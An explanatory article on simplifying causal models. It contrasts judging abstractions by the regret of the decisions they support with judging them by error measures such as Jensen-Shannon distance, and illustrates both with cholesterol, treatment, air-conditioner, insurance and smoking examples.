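# Judging simplified causal models by the decisions they support or by their resemblance to a reference model

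## Simplified causal models and the two ways to assess them

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system depend on one another. People use such models to predict the effects of changing one part from outside, such as how a new diet affects a patient's heart. Detailed causal models soon become unwieldy. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) notes that a litre of gas holds roughly 10²² particles. Nobody can measure them all, so physicists reason about temperature and pressure instead.

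There are two ways to judge whether a causal model is a good simplification of a more detailed one. The first is to take a particular decision problem, find the action that is best according to the simpler model, and work out how good that action really is. The second is to compare the two models' predictions about the effects of outside changes, regardless of how anyone plans to use either model. These assessments can rank the same two simplified models in opposite orders.

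The contrast is older than the mathematics of simplifying causal models. In *What is an Adequate Model?*, Weil (1983) contrasted "absolute" measures of adequacy, such as the correlation between a model's simulated values and the historical ones, with a decision-theoretic view that adequacy depends on the model's use. In philosophy of science, Parker (*Model Evaluation*) defends assessing models by their fitness for particular purposes and asks how this differs from assessing how accurately they represent their target.

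### Causal models and interventions

Blood carries cholesterol in several forms, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines built a small hypothetical model from these facts, with three variables: LDL (low or high), HDL (low or high) and heart disease (present or absent). Every variable has a *mechanism*, a rule that gives the probability of each of its values once the values of its direct causes are known. In this model, 40 percent of people have high LDL and 20 percent have high HDL, independently of each other. The mechanism for heart disease is as follows.

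| HDL | LDL | Probability of heart disease | Total cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | .4 | low |
| high | low | .1 | medium |
| low | high | .8 | medium |
| high | high | .3 | high |

An *intervention*, usually written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a value x from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines it as overriding the usual causes of X while leaving the processes behind the other variables unchanged. To compute its effects, one replaces the mechanism for X with the constant x and calculates the probabilities of the other variables from the remaining mechanisms.

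Intervening on a variable differs from observing its value. In the cholesterol model, learning that a patient has heart disease lowers the probability that the patient's HDL is high from 20 percent to about 7 percent. If somebody could give a patient heart disease by outside means, the probability would stay at 20 percent, because the disease would then be no evidence about HDL. A causal model therefore contains one probability distribution for the system left to itself and one for each intervention. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, limit each model to a list of allowed interventions, because some interventions are infeasible and others do not interest the modeller.

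### Replacing LDL and HDL with total cholesterol

Researchers once thought total cholesterol, the sum of the different kinds, was an important variable for heart disease risk. Rubenstein and colleagues recount that when experimenters put patients on diets that raised or lowered the total, some found that higher cholesterol led to less heart disease and others found the reverse. The results conflicted because diets that raise LDL and diets that raise HDL both raise the total but have opposite effects on heart disease.

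From here on, the *reference model* is the model with separate LDL and HDL, and an *abstracted model* is one with only total cholesterol and heart disease. A reference model need not be true. The one above omits very low-density lipoprotein, a third component of total cholesterol that *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) includes. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that the ground truth may be unavailable, in which case the most accurate model available can take its place. In other cases, the detailed model is itself the object of study and is known perfectly. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) gives the example of a neural network that researchers want to describe with a causal model a human can read.

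Two translation rules connect the models. The *state map* turns each detailed state into a coarse one. The last column of the table shows this map for the cholesterol case: both low becomes "low", both high becomes "high", and the two mixed states become "medium". Merging values this way is called coarsening.

The *intervention map* matches interventions in one model with interventions in the other. This is awkward in the cholesterol case because setting total cholesterol to medium can mean raising LDL and keeping HDL low, or the opposite. The risk of heart disease in the reference model is then .8 or .1, respectively. Spirtes and Scheines call do(total cholesterol = medium) ambiguous because it does not specify which combination to produce. They also say that a randomised trial of total cholesterol would not reveal that its result depended on how the experimenters had produced the change.

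Papers differ on the direction of the intervention map. Rubenstein and colleagues map each detailed intervention to a coarse one, and require every coarse intervention to have at least one detailed counterpart. Rischel and Weichwald map from coarse to detailed, assigning each coarse intervention a probability distribution over the detailed ones that might implement it. Their map can therefore represent that some ways of raising total cholesterol are more common than others. The abstracted model's accuracy depends on how common each way is.

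Suppose an analyst fits the total-cholesterol model to observations of the population that Spirtes and Scheines describe. Among people with medium total cholesterol, 8 in 11 have high LDL and 3 in 11 have high HDL, so the fitted risk for "medium" is (8 × .8 + 3 × .1) / 11, about .61. How accurately this same model predicts the effect of do(total cholesterol = medium) depends on the intervention map. The prediction is exactly right if the available diets produce the two mixed states in the same 8-to-3 ratio. If every diet works by raising LDL, the true risk is .8 and the model is off by .19. If every diet works by raising HDL, the true risk is .1 and the model is off by .51.

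The general requirement on a good abstraction is that it gives the same result whether one carries out an intervention in the detailed model and translates the result with the state map, or translates the intervention first and computes its result in the coarse model. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, finds this requirement, in exact or approximate form, in all the main proposals for defining abstraction. When the two results differ, the size of the difference can serve as a measure of error.

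Different routes to the same total can matter for one effect and not for another. In a second version of their example, Spirtes and Scheines set the risk of heart disease at .1 when both kinds of cholesterol are low, .3 when only one is high, and .8 when both are high. The risk at medium total cholesterol is then the same whichever kind is high. But in both versions HDL also causes another illness, "Disease 1", with probability .9 when HDL is high and .2 when it is low. Somebody can therefore ignore which kind of cholesterol went up if they care only about heart disease, but not if they care about Disease 1.

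Interventions are operations on a model, so using a causal model to predict the effect of a real action, such as prescribing a diet or drug, requires a link between the two. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) argues that a causal model makes no testable prediction about an action until we specify which intervention the action counts as. In the paper's stylised cholesterol model, a continuous score for heart disease averages twice the LDL level minus the HDL level. In the total-cholesterol model that fits the observational data, the average score is half the total. If an action raises average LDL from 0 to 1 and leaves HDL at 0, average total cholesterol rises to 1, so the total-cholesterol model predicts an average score of 1/2, but the real average is 2. If the action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, this result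 refutes the model. A defender could reply that the action was never a proper intervention on total cholesterol, but the paper shows that a sufficiently permissive use of that reply protects every model that fits the observational data from refutation.

### Tasks, expected utility and regret

To judge a model by its decisions one has to write the decision down. A *task* consists of a set of available actions and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of that outcome given the act. For a causal model M, an action a and outcomes o, this becomes

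EU_M(a) = Σ_o P_M(o | do(a)) · u(a, o).

Decision theorists disagree about how to read "the probability of an outcome given an act". The formula uses the interventional reading, which is the probability of the outcome if the agent brings *a* about from outside, rather than the probability one would infer from learning that *a* had occurred. Like the formula, *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) uses this reading and lets utility depend on the action as well as the outcome, so utility can include the effect of a treatment's price or side effects.

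The best decision depends on the size of the utilities as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is .6. Being dry with an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and being dry without an umbrella 10. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has .6 × 0 + .4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has .6 × 2 + .4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it even though the chance of rain is the same.

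The action that a model *recommends* is the one with the highest expected utility under that model's own probabilities. Call it a_M. Its *regret* is the amount of expected utility lost by following the recommendation:

Regret(M) = max_a EU\*(a) − EU\*(a_M).

The star means that both terms use the true probabilities, or the reference model's probabilities when the true ones are unavailable. Kinney and Watson's method for coarsening variables centres on the first term, the maximum expected utility. Regret is never negative, and it is zero whenever the recommended action is actually optimal, which can happen even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong.

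### Three treatments and two models

In this invented example, a patient can receive one of three treatments, whose true recovery rates are .60, .58 and .20. Two simplified models, A and B, give different estimates of these rates.

| | First treatment | Second treatment | Third treatment | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True recovery rate | .60 | .58 | .20 | |
| Model A | .57 | .59 | .20 | .03 |
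| Model B | .90 | .50 | .10 | .30 |

A is far better than B when judged by resemblance. Its largest error is a tenth of B's, and it is closer to the truth for every treatment.

If the only goal is for the patient to recover, with utility 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, expected utility equals the recovery rate. A doctor who follows A picks the second treatment, because .59 exceeds .57, and has a regret of .60 − .58 = .02. A doctor who follows B picks the first treatment, which is the best one, and has a regret of 0, because B ranks that treatment first even though it greatly overstates the benefit.

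Next, suppose the first treatment has a drawback, perhaps severe side effects, that lowers its utility by .35. Recovery is unaffected, so the errors of the two models stay the same. But the true expected utilities are now .25, .58 and .20, so the second treatment is best. Under model A, the first two treatments have expected utilities of .22 and .59, so a doctor who follows it picks the second and has regret 0. Under model B, they have expected utilities of .55 and .50, so a doctor who follows it still picks the first and has regret .58 − .25 = .33.

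The same comparison can be made for any cost c of the first treatment, not only .35. By the true rates, the first treatment is better when c is below .02, and the second is better when c is above .02. Under model A, the second treatment is better at any cost from zero up, so the model's regret is .02 − c for costs below .02 and zero from there on. Under model B, the first treatment is better until c reaches .40, so the model's regret is c − .02 between .02 and .40, rising to nearly .38, and zero at other costs. B is therefore the better model for a doctor who knows that c is zero, but only by .02, while A is better by .33 for a doctor who knows that c is .35.

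### The conditional thesis

Rischel and Weichwald propose choosing between the two assessments according to whether the task is known. If it is, they hold, one can evaluate the abstracted model directly by the actions it recommends for that task, and the model need not approximate any reference model as long as it is useful. If nobody knows what the model will be used for, one has to fall back on an error measure that rates models by their resemblance to a reference model, with the aim of selecting models that serve a wide range of tasks. They credit the claim about known tasks to Kinney and Watson.

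Rischel and Weichwald raise the thesis while objecting to the error measure of Beckers and colleagues, which requires the modeller to choose a distance between outcomes so that the measure can give more weight to the aspects of interest. They argue that choosing this distance already takes detailed knowledge of the system and of the model's intended use, and that a modeller who knows that much could score the actions the model recommends instead. For when the modeller lacks that knowledge, they want an error measure that does not refer to the model's use.

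For the three treatments, the thesis implies that an assessor who knows the first treatment costs nothing should choose model B, and one who knows it costs .35 should choose model A. An assessor who doesn't know what the treatments cost or what other decisions the model might be used for should choose model A, because its recovery rates are closer to those of the reference model.

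## Measuring how closely an abstracted model reproduces the reference model

In the example of the three treatments, both simplified models gave a recovery rate for each treatment, so finding their errors took only subtraction. But an abstracted model usually has different variables from its reference model, so comparing the two requires translating between their variables first. There are several ways to turn the comparison into a single number, and they can give conflicting results for the same pair of models.

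### Two routes to a coarse outcome

Beckers and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a climate example. The reference model contains wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points in the equatorial Pacific, and wind influences temperature. The abstracted model replaces all the wind speeds with one coarse variable and all the temperatures with another. One value of the coarse temperature variable corresponds to El Niño, a recurrent warming of the ocean there. For any setting of the wind speeds, the coarse temperature can be computed either by running the reference model and translating the resulting temperatures into the coarse variable, or by translating the wind speeds into their coarse variable and running the abstracted model.

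The abstraction is exact if the two routes give the same result for every allowed intervention. In practice they rarely do, so Beckers and colleagues measure how far apart the results are.

They start with deterministic models, in which the only uncertainty concerns background factors that the model does not explain. A full specification of these factors is a *context*, and a context and an intervention together determine the value of every variable. The distance between a reference model L and an abstracted model H is the largest gap over all allowed interventions i and contexts u:

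distance(L, H) = max over i and u of d( τ(L(u, i)), H(u′, ω(i)) ).

Here τ is the state map, ω is the intervention map, u′ is the abstracted model's counterpart of the context u, and d is a distance between coarse outcomes. If the contexts can be matched in several ways, the definition uses the one that gives the smallest result. A distance of α means the abstracted model's prediction is always within α of the reference model's translated prediction.

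For models that assign probabilities to contexts, the authors replace the maximum over contexts with an average but keep the maximum over interventions. For people who worry only about serious errors, they also offer a version that measures the probability that the gap reaches some threshold. Suppose one model's temperature forecasts are always off by 1 degree, while another's are right nine times in ten and off by 10 degrees otherwise. Both have an average error of 1 degree. With a threshold of 5 degrees, the first has an error of 0 and the second an error of 0.1.

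### Allowing for how people carry out an intervention

Taking the maximum over all detailed interventions can be too strict. One could bring a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan most likely spreads the warmth fairly evenly. Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an *intervention distribution*, which gives the probability of each detailed intervention that could implement a given coarse one. They use these probabilities to average the gap over the detailed interventions, and take the maximum only over the coarse ones.

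The total-cholesterol model shows how much this matters. Let the distance between two outcomes be 1 if they differ on whether the patient has heart disease, and 0 otherwise. If the contexts are matched as well as possible, the average distance across contexts is the difference between the two models' risks of heart disease. At medium total cholesterol, that difference is .19 for interventions that raise LDL and .51 for those that raise HDL, so the worst-case distance is .51. If 8 in 11 interventions raise LDL and 3 in 11 raise HDL, the average distance across interventions is (8 × .19 + 3 × .51) / 11, about .28.

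Some older measures count differences between causal models without measuring their size. The structural Hamming distance counts the pairs of variables that the two models connect differently. The structural intervention distance counts the pairs for which the models differ at all in the effect of setting one variable on the other. Beckers and colleagues object that the structural intervention distance covers only interventions on single variables, although some models can be told apart only by intervening on several variables at once. Both measures also require the two models to have the same variables, so they can't be used to compare a model with its abstraction.

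### The dispute over choosing a distance

The formula above needs a distance d between coarse outcomes, and Beckers and colleagues leave that choice to the user. Their example is a model with five variables, two of which are gender and height, and a distance of the form

d = √( w₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + … + w₅(x₅ − x₅′)² ).

The weights w represent how much the researcher cares about each variable. A researcher with no interest in gender gives it a weight of 0, so wrong predictions about gender add nothing to the error. Another researcher might care about gender and give height a weight of 0.

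These weights can determine whether an abstraction counts as good. In Spirtes and Scheines's second version of the cholesterol example, when total cholesterol is medium, the risk of heart disease is the same whichever kind of cholesterol is high, but the risk of Disease 1 is .2 in one case and .9 in the other. A total-cholesterol model fitted to the population gives a Disease 1 risk of .39. Its worst-case error is 0 if a researcher puts all the weight on heart disease, and .51 if all the weight is on Disease 1.

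Rischel and Weichwald have two objections to this approach. One is that it gets the order of work wrong, because a distance between coarse outcomes can't be defined until the analyst has chosen the coarse variables. Someone still searching for a good abstraction would have to decide how important each new variable is as soon as they invent it. Two candidates with different coarse variables would also need different distances, so their errors might not be comparable.

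This objection is strongest when an algorithm constructs the coarse variables and nobody yet knows what they mean. It is weaker in the cholesterol case, where heart disease is the same variable in both models and the analyst can choose a distance for it in advance.

Their other objection, which led to the conditional thesis, is that anyone who knows enough about the model's use to choose a distance could score the recommended actions instead. But a cardiologist may know that heart disease is the outcome that matters without knowing which treatments will be available or what they will cost. That is enough to choose weights but too little to compute regret, and some error measures are designed for such partly known uses.

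### A measure without a distance between outcomes

Rischel and Weichwald compare probability distributions using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. Suppose we toss a fair coin to choose one of two distributions, then draw an outcome from it. The divergence is the average information, in bits, that the outcome gives about which distribution we chose. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no possible outcomes in common. The *Jensen-Shannon distance* is the square root of the divergence.

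The intervention map turns each coarse intervention into a random choice among detailed ones. The error for that intervention is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the abstracted model's prediction and the reference model's translated prediction under that random choice. The abstraction's overall error is the largest of these errors across all coarse interventions, including joint interventions on several variables and no intervention.

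The table applies this measure to the total-cholesterol model, alongside the average gap that Beckers and colleagues use.

| How diets bring total cholesterol to medium | Average gap | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| All raise LDL | .19 | .18 |
| All raise HDL | .51 | .47 |
| 8 in 11 raise LDL, 3 in 11 raise HDL | .28 | 0 |

The two measures roughly agree when all diets work the same way, but they differ in the last row. The average gap compares the models one diet at a time, and the abstracted model is wrong about each diet. The Jensen-Shannon measure is zero because it pools the diets first, which gives a risk of .61, exactly as the abstracted model predicts. That zero is appropriate for a health authority that prescribes diets in these proportions and wants to forecast the number of cases. It would mislead a doctor who gives one patient a diet that raises LDL, since that patient's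 risk is .8.

Rischel and Weichwald's measure uses no distance between outcomes, so it ignores how far a wrong value is from the right one. Suppose the reference model predicts a temperature of 22 degrees with certainty. An abstracted model that predicts 21 degrees with certainty has a Jensen-Shannon distance of 1 from it, and so does one that predicts 90 degrees with certainty. Rischel and Weichwald say that their measure avoids an arbitrary choice of distance, but counting every wrong value as equally wrong is also a choice, and a poor one for quantities such as temperature.

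### Two air conditioners

The main reason Rischel and Weichwald give for choosing the Jensen-Shannon distance is how it behaves when someone simplifies a model twice. They show this with a room that has two air conditioners. Each has settings from 1 to 100, which are independent and equally likely, and the temperature scale also runs from 1 to 100. The probability that the temperature is n is proportional to

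- 1/n² if both air conditioners are at 100,
- 1/n³ if the first is at 100 and the second is not,
- 1/100ⁿ if the first is not at 100.

The first simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner on the temperature. The next one removes the influence of the first air conditioner as well. Each new model otherwise stays as close as possible to the one before it. If somebody sets both air conditioners to 100, the three models give these probabilities:

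| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | .612 | .153 | .235 |
| Only the first air conditioner matters | .830 | .104 | .066 |
| Neither matters | .988 | .011 | .001 |

The final model is badly wrong about this intervention. The temperature exceeds 1 in 39 percent of cases according to the reference model, but in only about 1.2 percent according to the final model. (The paper gives the latter figure as 0.01 percent, which does not follow from its formulas.)

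A common way to compare distributions is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a reference distribution p and an approximation q, it is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, averaged according to p. Rischel and Weichwald computed both measures for each step and for the two steps together.

| Comparison | Kullback-Leibler | Jensen-Shannon distance |
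|---|---|---|
| Reference model and middle model | .22 | .20 |
| Middle model and final model | .39 | .22 |
| Sum of the two steps | .61 | .42 |
| Reference model and final model | 1.52 | .37 |

By the Kullback-Leibler measure, the overall error is about two and a half times the sum of the errors at each step. The difference comes from temperatures of 3 or more (the last column of the previous table), which are almost 90 times less likely in the final model than in the middle one. The measure weights this ratio by how often the model used as the standard of comparison produces such temperatures, which is 7 percent of the time for the middle model and 24 percent for the reference model.

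The overall error of two abstraction steps has no upper bound, even when the error of each step is small. Rischel and Weichwald prove this with three distributions over the positive integers: r(x) is proportional to 1/x², q(x) is proportional to 1/x³, and p(x) is 1/2ˣ. The logarithm of q(x)/p(x) grows roughly like x, so the terms of KL(q, p) shrink like x/x³ = 1/x² and have a finite sum. KL(r, q) is also finite. But the terms of KL(r, p) shrink only like x/x² = 1/x, so their sum is infinite. By mixing these distributions and cutting them off at a large number, Rischel and Weichwald construct finite cases in which the error of each step is as small as one likes while the overall error is as large as one likes.

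The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. It equals half the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from that average plus half the divergence of q from it. The average gives each outcome at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so no ratio can exceed 2. The published figures use natural logarithms, which make the largest possible distance about .83. In bits, the two steps are about .24 and .26, and the overall distance is about .45, still less than their sum.

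### Why Jensen-Shannon errors add up

An error measure is *compositional* if the error of two simplifications in a row is at most the sum of their separate errors. Rischel and Weichwald prove that their measure has this property. Suppose an analyst simplifies a model M to M′ with error e₁, and then M′ to M″ with error e₂. For any intervention in M″, there are three predictions to compare, all in terms of M″'s variables:

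- A, the prediction of M″ itself
- B, the prediction of M′, translated once
- C, the prediction of M, translated twice

A and B are at most e₂ apart, by the definition of e₂. B and C both begin with a random choice of intervention in M′, and for each such intervention the prediction of M′ is at most e₁ from the translated prediction of M. The random choice cannot make the distance larger than it is for the worst single intervention. The final translation into M″'s variables cannot increase the distance, because merging outcomes never adds information about which distribution they came from. (For the same reason, a model with only one possible state always has an error of zero.) B and C are therefore at most e₁ apart.

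The Jensen-Shannon distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. A and C are therefore at most e₁ + e₂ apart. Since this holds for every intervention, it also holds for the maximum.

The proof works for any distance with these properties, but for distances based on a user's choice of d, errors add up only if translation by the state map never increases distances. In Rischel and Weichwald's framework, the approach of Beckers and colleagues corresponds to the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If two detailed states are 1 apart and the state map sends them to coarse states that are 2 apart, translation doubles the error.

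Beckers and colleagues describe the ideal gas law as the result of two steps, first approximating collisions between particles as frictionless and elastic, and then replacing the particles' kinetic energy with temperature. When an approximation with error α comes first and an exact abstraction second, the overall error can be as large as kα, where k is the largest factor by which the state map stretches the gap between the original model's outcomes and those of its approximation. If the exact abstraction comes first, the overall error is at most α.

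### Simplifying a model in stages

Compositional error matters because people often develop models step by step. Different specialists may simplify different parts of a large model, and a team may spend years checking M′ against experiments before anyone proposes M″. If the error measure is compositional, the team can compare M″ with M′ alone and still know how far M″ can be from M. Otherwise, they have to compare every new version with M, and evidence that M′ is accurate may be of little use in judging M″.

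The same reasoning applies to the gap between the reference model and the real system. If that gap is at most ε, an abstraction with error e relative to the reference model differs from the real system by at most ε + e. Rischel and Weichwald suggest estimating ε experimentally, with a game in which a player tries to tell real measurements from simulated ones.

These sums are only upper limits. An abstracted model can be closer to reality than its reference model, for example if the simplification removes a mistake. The limits also become useless after many steps. Twenty steps with an error of .05 each give a limit of 1, but the Jensen-Shannon distance in bits never exceeds 1 for any two models.

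### When one label covers different effects

In the total cholesterol example, one label, "medium", covers two states with different effects. Most definitions of abstraction forbid this, allowing two detailed values to share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call this rule the *abstract invariance condition* in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. They point out that the rule is hard to check because researchers rarely know the true model, and that any simplification that discards causally relevant information breaks it.

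The main example has two insurance companies that each sell three plans. The probability that a claim succeeds is .9 under plans 1 and 3 and .1 under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. An analyst who records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive cannot determine the effect of do(plan = cheap), because the success rate could be .9 (plan 1) or .1 (plan 2).

Xia and Bareinboim resolve the ambiguity by reading do(plan = cheap) as a random choice between the cheap plans, in the proportions each company normally sells them. At the first company, four in five customers with a cheap plan have plan 1, so the success rate is .8 × .9 + .2 × .1 = .74. At the second company, only one in five have plan 1, so the rate is .26. They call a model built this way a *projected abstraction* and prove that, under this reading of interventions, it gives the same answer as the detailed model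 to every question one can ask in coarse terms.

The method changes the causal structure by adding an arrow from company to claims. In the detailed model, the company affects claims only through the plan it sells. In the coarse model, the company also affects claims directly, because it determines which cheap plan a customer is likely to have. Without this arrow, the coarse model would wrongly imply that do(plan = cheap) has the same effect at both companies.

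Rischel and Weichwald instead expect ambiguity to show up as a large error when a coarse intervention can stand for detailed ones with very different effects. Their definition does not guarantee this, as the zero in the cholesterol table shows. In the insurance example, however, some error is unavoidable because no single mechanism for claims in the coarse model can match both the interventional and the observed success rates. Their intervention map chooses between the cheap plans without regard to the company, so the success rate under do(plan = cheap) is the same at both companies, but among customers who already have cheap plans, the rates are .74 and .26.

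A projected abstraction has no such error, but its accuracy depends on the usual proportions holding. A customer who deliberately picks plan 2 from the first company has a success rate of .1, so the coarse model's rate of .74 does not help them.

### Testing the measures on simulated systems

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with known correct abstractions. The systems included a gas of individual particles, abstracted as a gas law, a population of individual predators and prey, abstracted as population equations, and a transistor-level simulation of an old processor. They also made faulty versions of the abstractions and checked whether each measure gave low errors to the correct ones and higher errors to the faulty ones. Measures that compare interventions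 in the two models best separated correct abstractions from faulty ones. Many of the other measures applied to only a few systems or gave high errors to correct abstractions.

The next test used six subtler faults. Each faulty abstraction either matches the correct one as long as nobody intervenes, or fails only under particular interventions. For each fault, every measure was run 100 times on the correct and faulty versions, and the scores were tested for significant differences. None of the measures based on observed outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information content detected the faults consistently. The results for the interventional measures were mixed.

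One of these, *interchange intervention accuracy*, comes from research on neural networks. It copies part of the internal state from one run into another and checks whether the two models' outputs still match. The other, the paper's own *Causal Abstraction Error*, averages the gap between the two routes over a sample of interventions. Its full version also disturbs the detailed variables that the abstraction leaves out and counts any resulting change as error.

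| Fault in the abstraction | Interchange intervention accuracy | Causal Abstraction Error without the omitted-variable test | Full Causal Abstraction Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An omitted resource affects the number of prey | missed | missed | detected |
| 2. Two omitted variables can activate the outcome by a second path | missed | missed | detected |
| 3. An intermediate variable is wrong, but a later rule compensates | missed | detected | detected |
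| 4. A variable with no effect on the outcome appears as its cause | detected | detected | detected |
| 5. A rule is wrong only for a value that never occurs naturally | detected | detected | detected |
| 6. A real cause of the outcome appears to have no effect | missed | detected | detected |

The second fault shows why omitted variables need a separate test. The correct abstraction is a chain in which X affects M and M affects Y. In the faulty case, Y is also active whenever exactly one of two omitted variables is active. Both omitted variables are normally inactive, so no intervention on X, M or Y reveals the extra path.

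Beckers and colleagues' definition can in principle expose such faults. Under their translation rule, setting an omitted variable in the reference model corresponds to doing nothing in the abstracted model, so any effect of setting it adds to the worst-case distance. Rischel and Weichwald's definition assigns every detailed variable to a coarse one, so it does not allow omitted variables.

The evidence for the omitted-variable test is narrow. In the main set of systems, only a logic circuit and a gene network have omitted variables, so the support comes mostly from the first two faults, which the test's inventors designed so that detecting them would require it. The test also made the fifth fault harder to detect, because the added disturbances raised the error of the correct abstraction. All the abstracted models in the study were deterministic. The authors also acknowledge that a sufficiently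 contrived state map could still make a bad abstraction pass.

The Causal Abstraction Error averages over interventions, which makes it practical to estimate from samples. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a fault, but rare faults require more. In one test, a small neural network ranked the items in a list, and the faulty abstraction was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. Even after detection, a fault that affects one case in fifteen adds little to an average, whereas a maximum gives it full weight.

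Averaging also makes compositionality harder to guarantee. Méloux and colleagues prove that their errors add up when gaps are measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. But the proof assumes that the intervention distributions at the different levels are compatible. Otherwise, M′ could have a small average error because it is accurate for common interventions, while M″ relies mainly on the rare ones for which M′ is wrong.

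The study tested whether measures can identify incorrect mechanisms, not whether those mechanisms would lead to bad decisions. In the third fault, the detailed system has m = 2x and z = m + 3, while the faulty abstraction has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so somebody who can set only x and cares only about z loses nothing by using the faulty model. But if somebody can set m directly and sets it to 6, the faulty model predicts that z will be 7, when it will be 9.

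## Choosing a coarser model by expected utility

The error measures in the previous section assess an existing coarse model. If the task is known, modelers can also use it to decide which detailed values to merge when building the model. Kinney and Watson do this by modifying *causal feature learning*, a method that merges values according to their causes and effects, regardless of how the model will be used.

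### Causal feature learning

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, wanted to find out which features of an image cause a behaviour, such as the firing of a neuron. Many changes to an image's pixels make no difference to the neuron. The authors therefore put two images in the same class if the neuron is equally likely to fire whichever of them an experimenter shows. In general, two values of a cause C belong together if

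P(e | do(c₁)) = P(e | do(c₂)) for every value e of the effect E.

The classes become the values of a new, coarser cause. Total cholesterol fails this test, and *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (Chalupka, 2017) uses it as an example of an unfortunate choice of variable.

Sometimes the effect needs coarsening too. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, studied maps of wind and sea temperature, each with 495 grid points. Their version of the method also merges two values of the effect if they are equally likely under every intervention on the cause:

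P(e₁ | do(c)) = P(e₂ | do(c)) for every value c of C.

Checking these rules directly would take a separate experiment for every value of the cause, so the method first sorts the values using observational data alone. In the neuron study, Chalupka and colleagues illustrate this with simulated images that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. Horizontal bars make the neuron more likely to fire. Vertical bars don't affect it, but a hidden factor both produces them and excites the neuron.

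| Bars in the image | Probability of firing when the image occurs naturally | Probability of firing when an experimenter sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1/6 |
| Vertical only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Horizontal only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Both | 1 | 5/6 |

Observation yields four classes. An experimenter who then tests one image from each class finds only two different effects and merges the four classes into two.

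This shortcut requires images in the same observed class to have the same effect. According to the *Causal Coarsening Theorem*, they almost always do, in the technical sense that the exceptions have *Lebesgue measure zero*. This means that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of probability distributions, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. The neuron paper constructs some of these exceptions. The original theorem covers distributions that share a given set of observed classes. Chalupka later restated it for distributions with the same causal classes and the same pattern of confounding, meaning which images are equally likely in every state of the hidden factors.

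In the climate study, Chalupka and colleagues point out that only a measure-zero set of distributions allows any merging under the strict rules, which require exact equality, so scientists who use coarse variables must be assuming that the rules hold approximately. In *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) propose approximate classes, in which the average effect of any sizeable part of a class is close to the average for the whole class.

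### Merging by expected utility

Kinney and Watson have two complaints about causal feature learning. It can keep options apart when the difference between them is trivial, and it can merge outcomes that matter very differently to the person deciding. Their alternative, *pragmatic causal feature learning*, starts from the first term in the formula for regret, the highest expected utility the agent can reach. Call it η. The method then uses two rules:

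- Two options belong together if both have expected utility η, or if both have less than η.
- Two outcomes belong together if their utilities are equal under every option.

The rule for options separates the best options from the rest. If a class contained both a best option and a worse one, an agent who chose that class could end up with less than η. Merging two inferior options carries no such risk, because the agent has no reason to choose either. The rule for outcomes doesn't use probabilities.

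### The smoking example

Kinney and Watson illustrate both complaints with a person deciding whether to smoke Marlboro, smoke another brand or not smoke. The outcome is the person's age at death. Each cell gives the probability of that outcome under an intervention that sets the smoking habit, followed by its utility in brackets.

| Habit | Under 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
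|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | .026 (−950) | .25 (1100) | .698 (2100) | .026 (2150) | 1772.0 |
| Other brands | .024 (−990) | .25 (1050) | .702 (2050) | .024 (2145) | 1729.3 |
| Nothing | .001 (−1000) | .05 (1000) | .948 (2000) | .001 (2050) | 1947.05 |

For Marlboro, the sum is .026 × (−950) + .25 × 1100 + .698 × 2100 + .026 × 2150 = 1772.0. Not smoking has the highest expected utility, so η is 1947.05.

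Causal feature learning keeps the two brands separate because their probabilities differ slightly, and merges death before 50 with death at 90 or over because these are equally likely under each habit. The pragmatic version merges the brands because both fall short of η, and keeps early and late death separate because their utilities differ.

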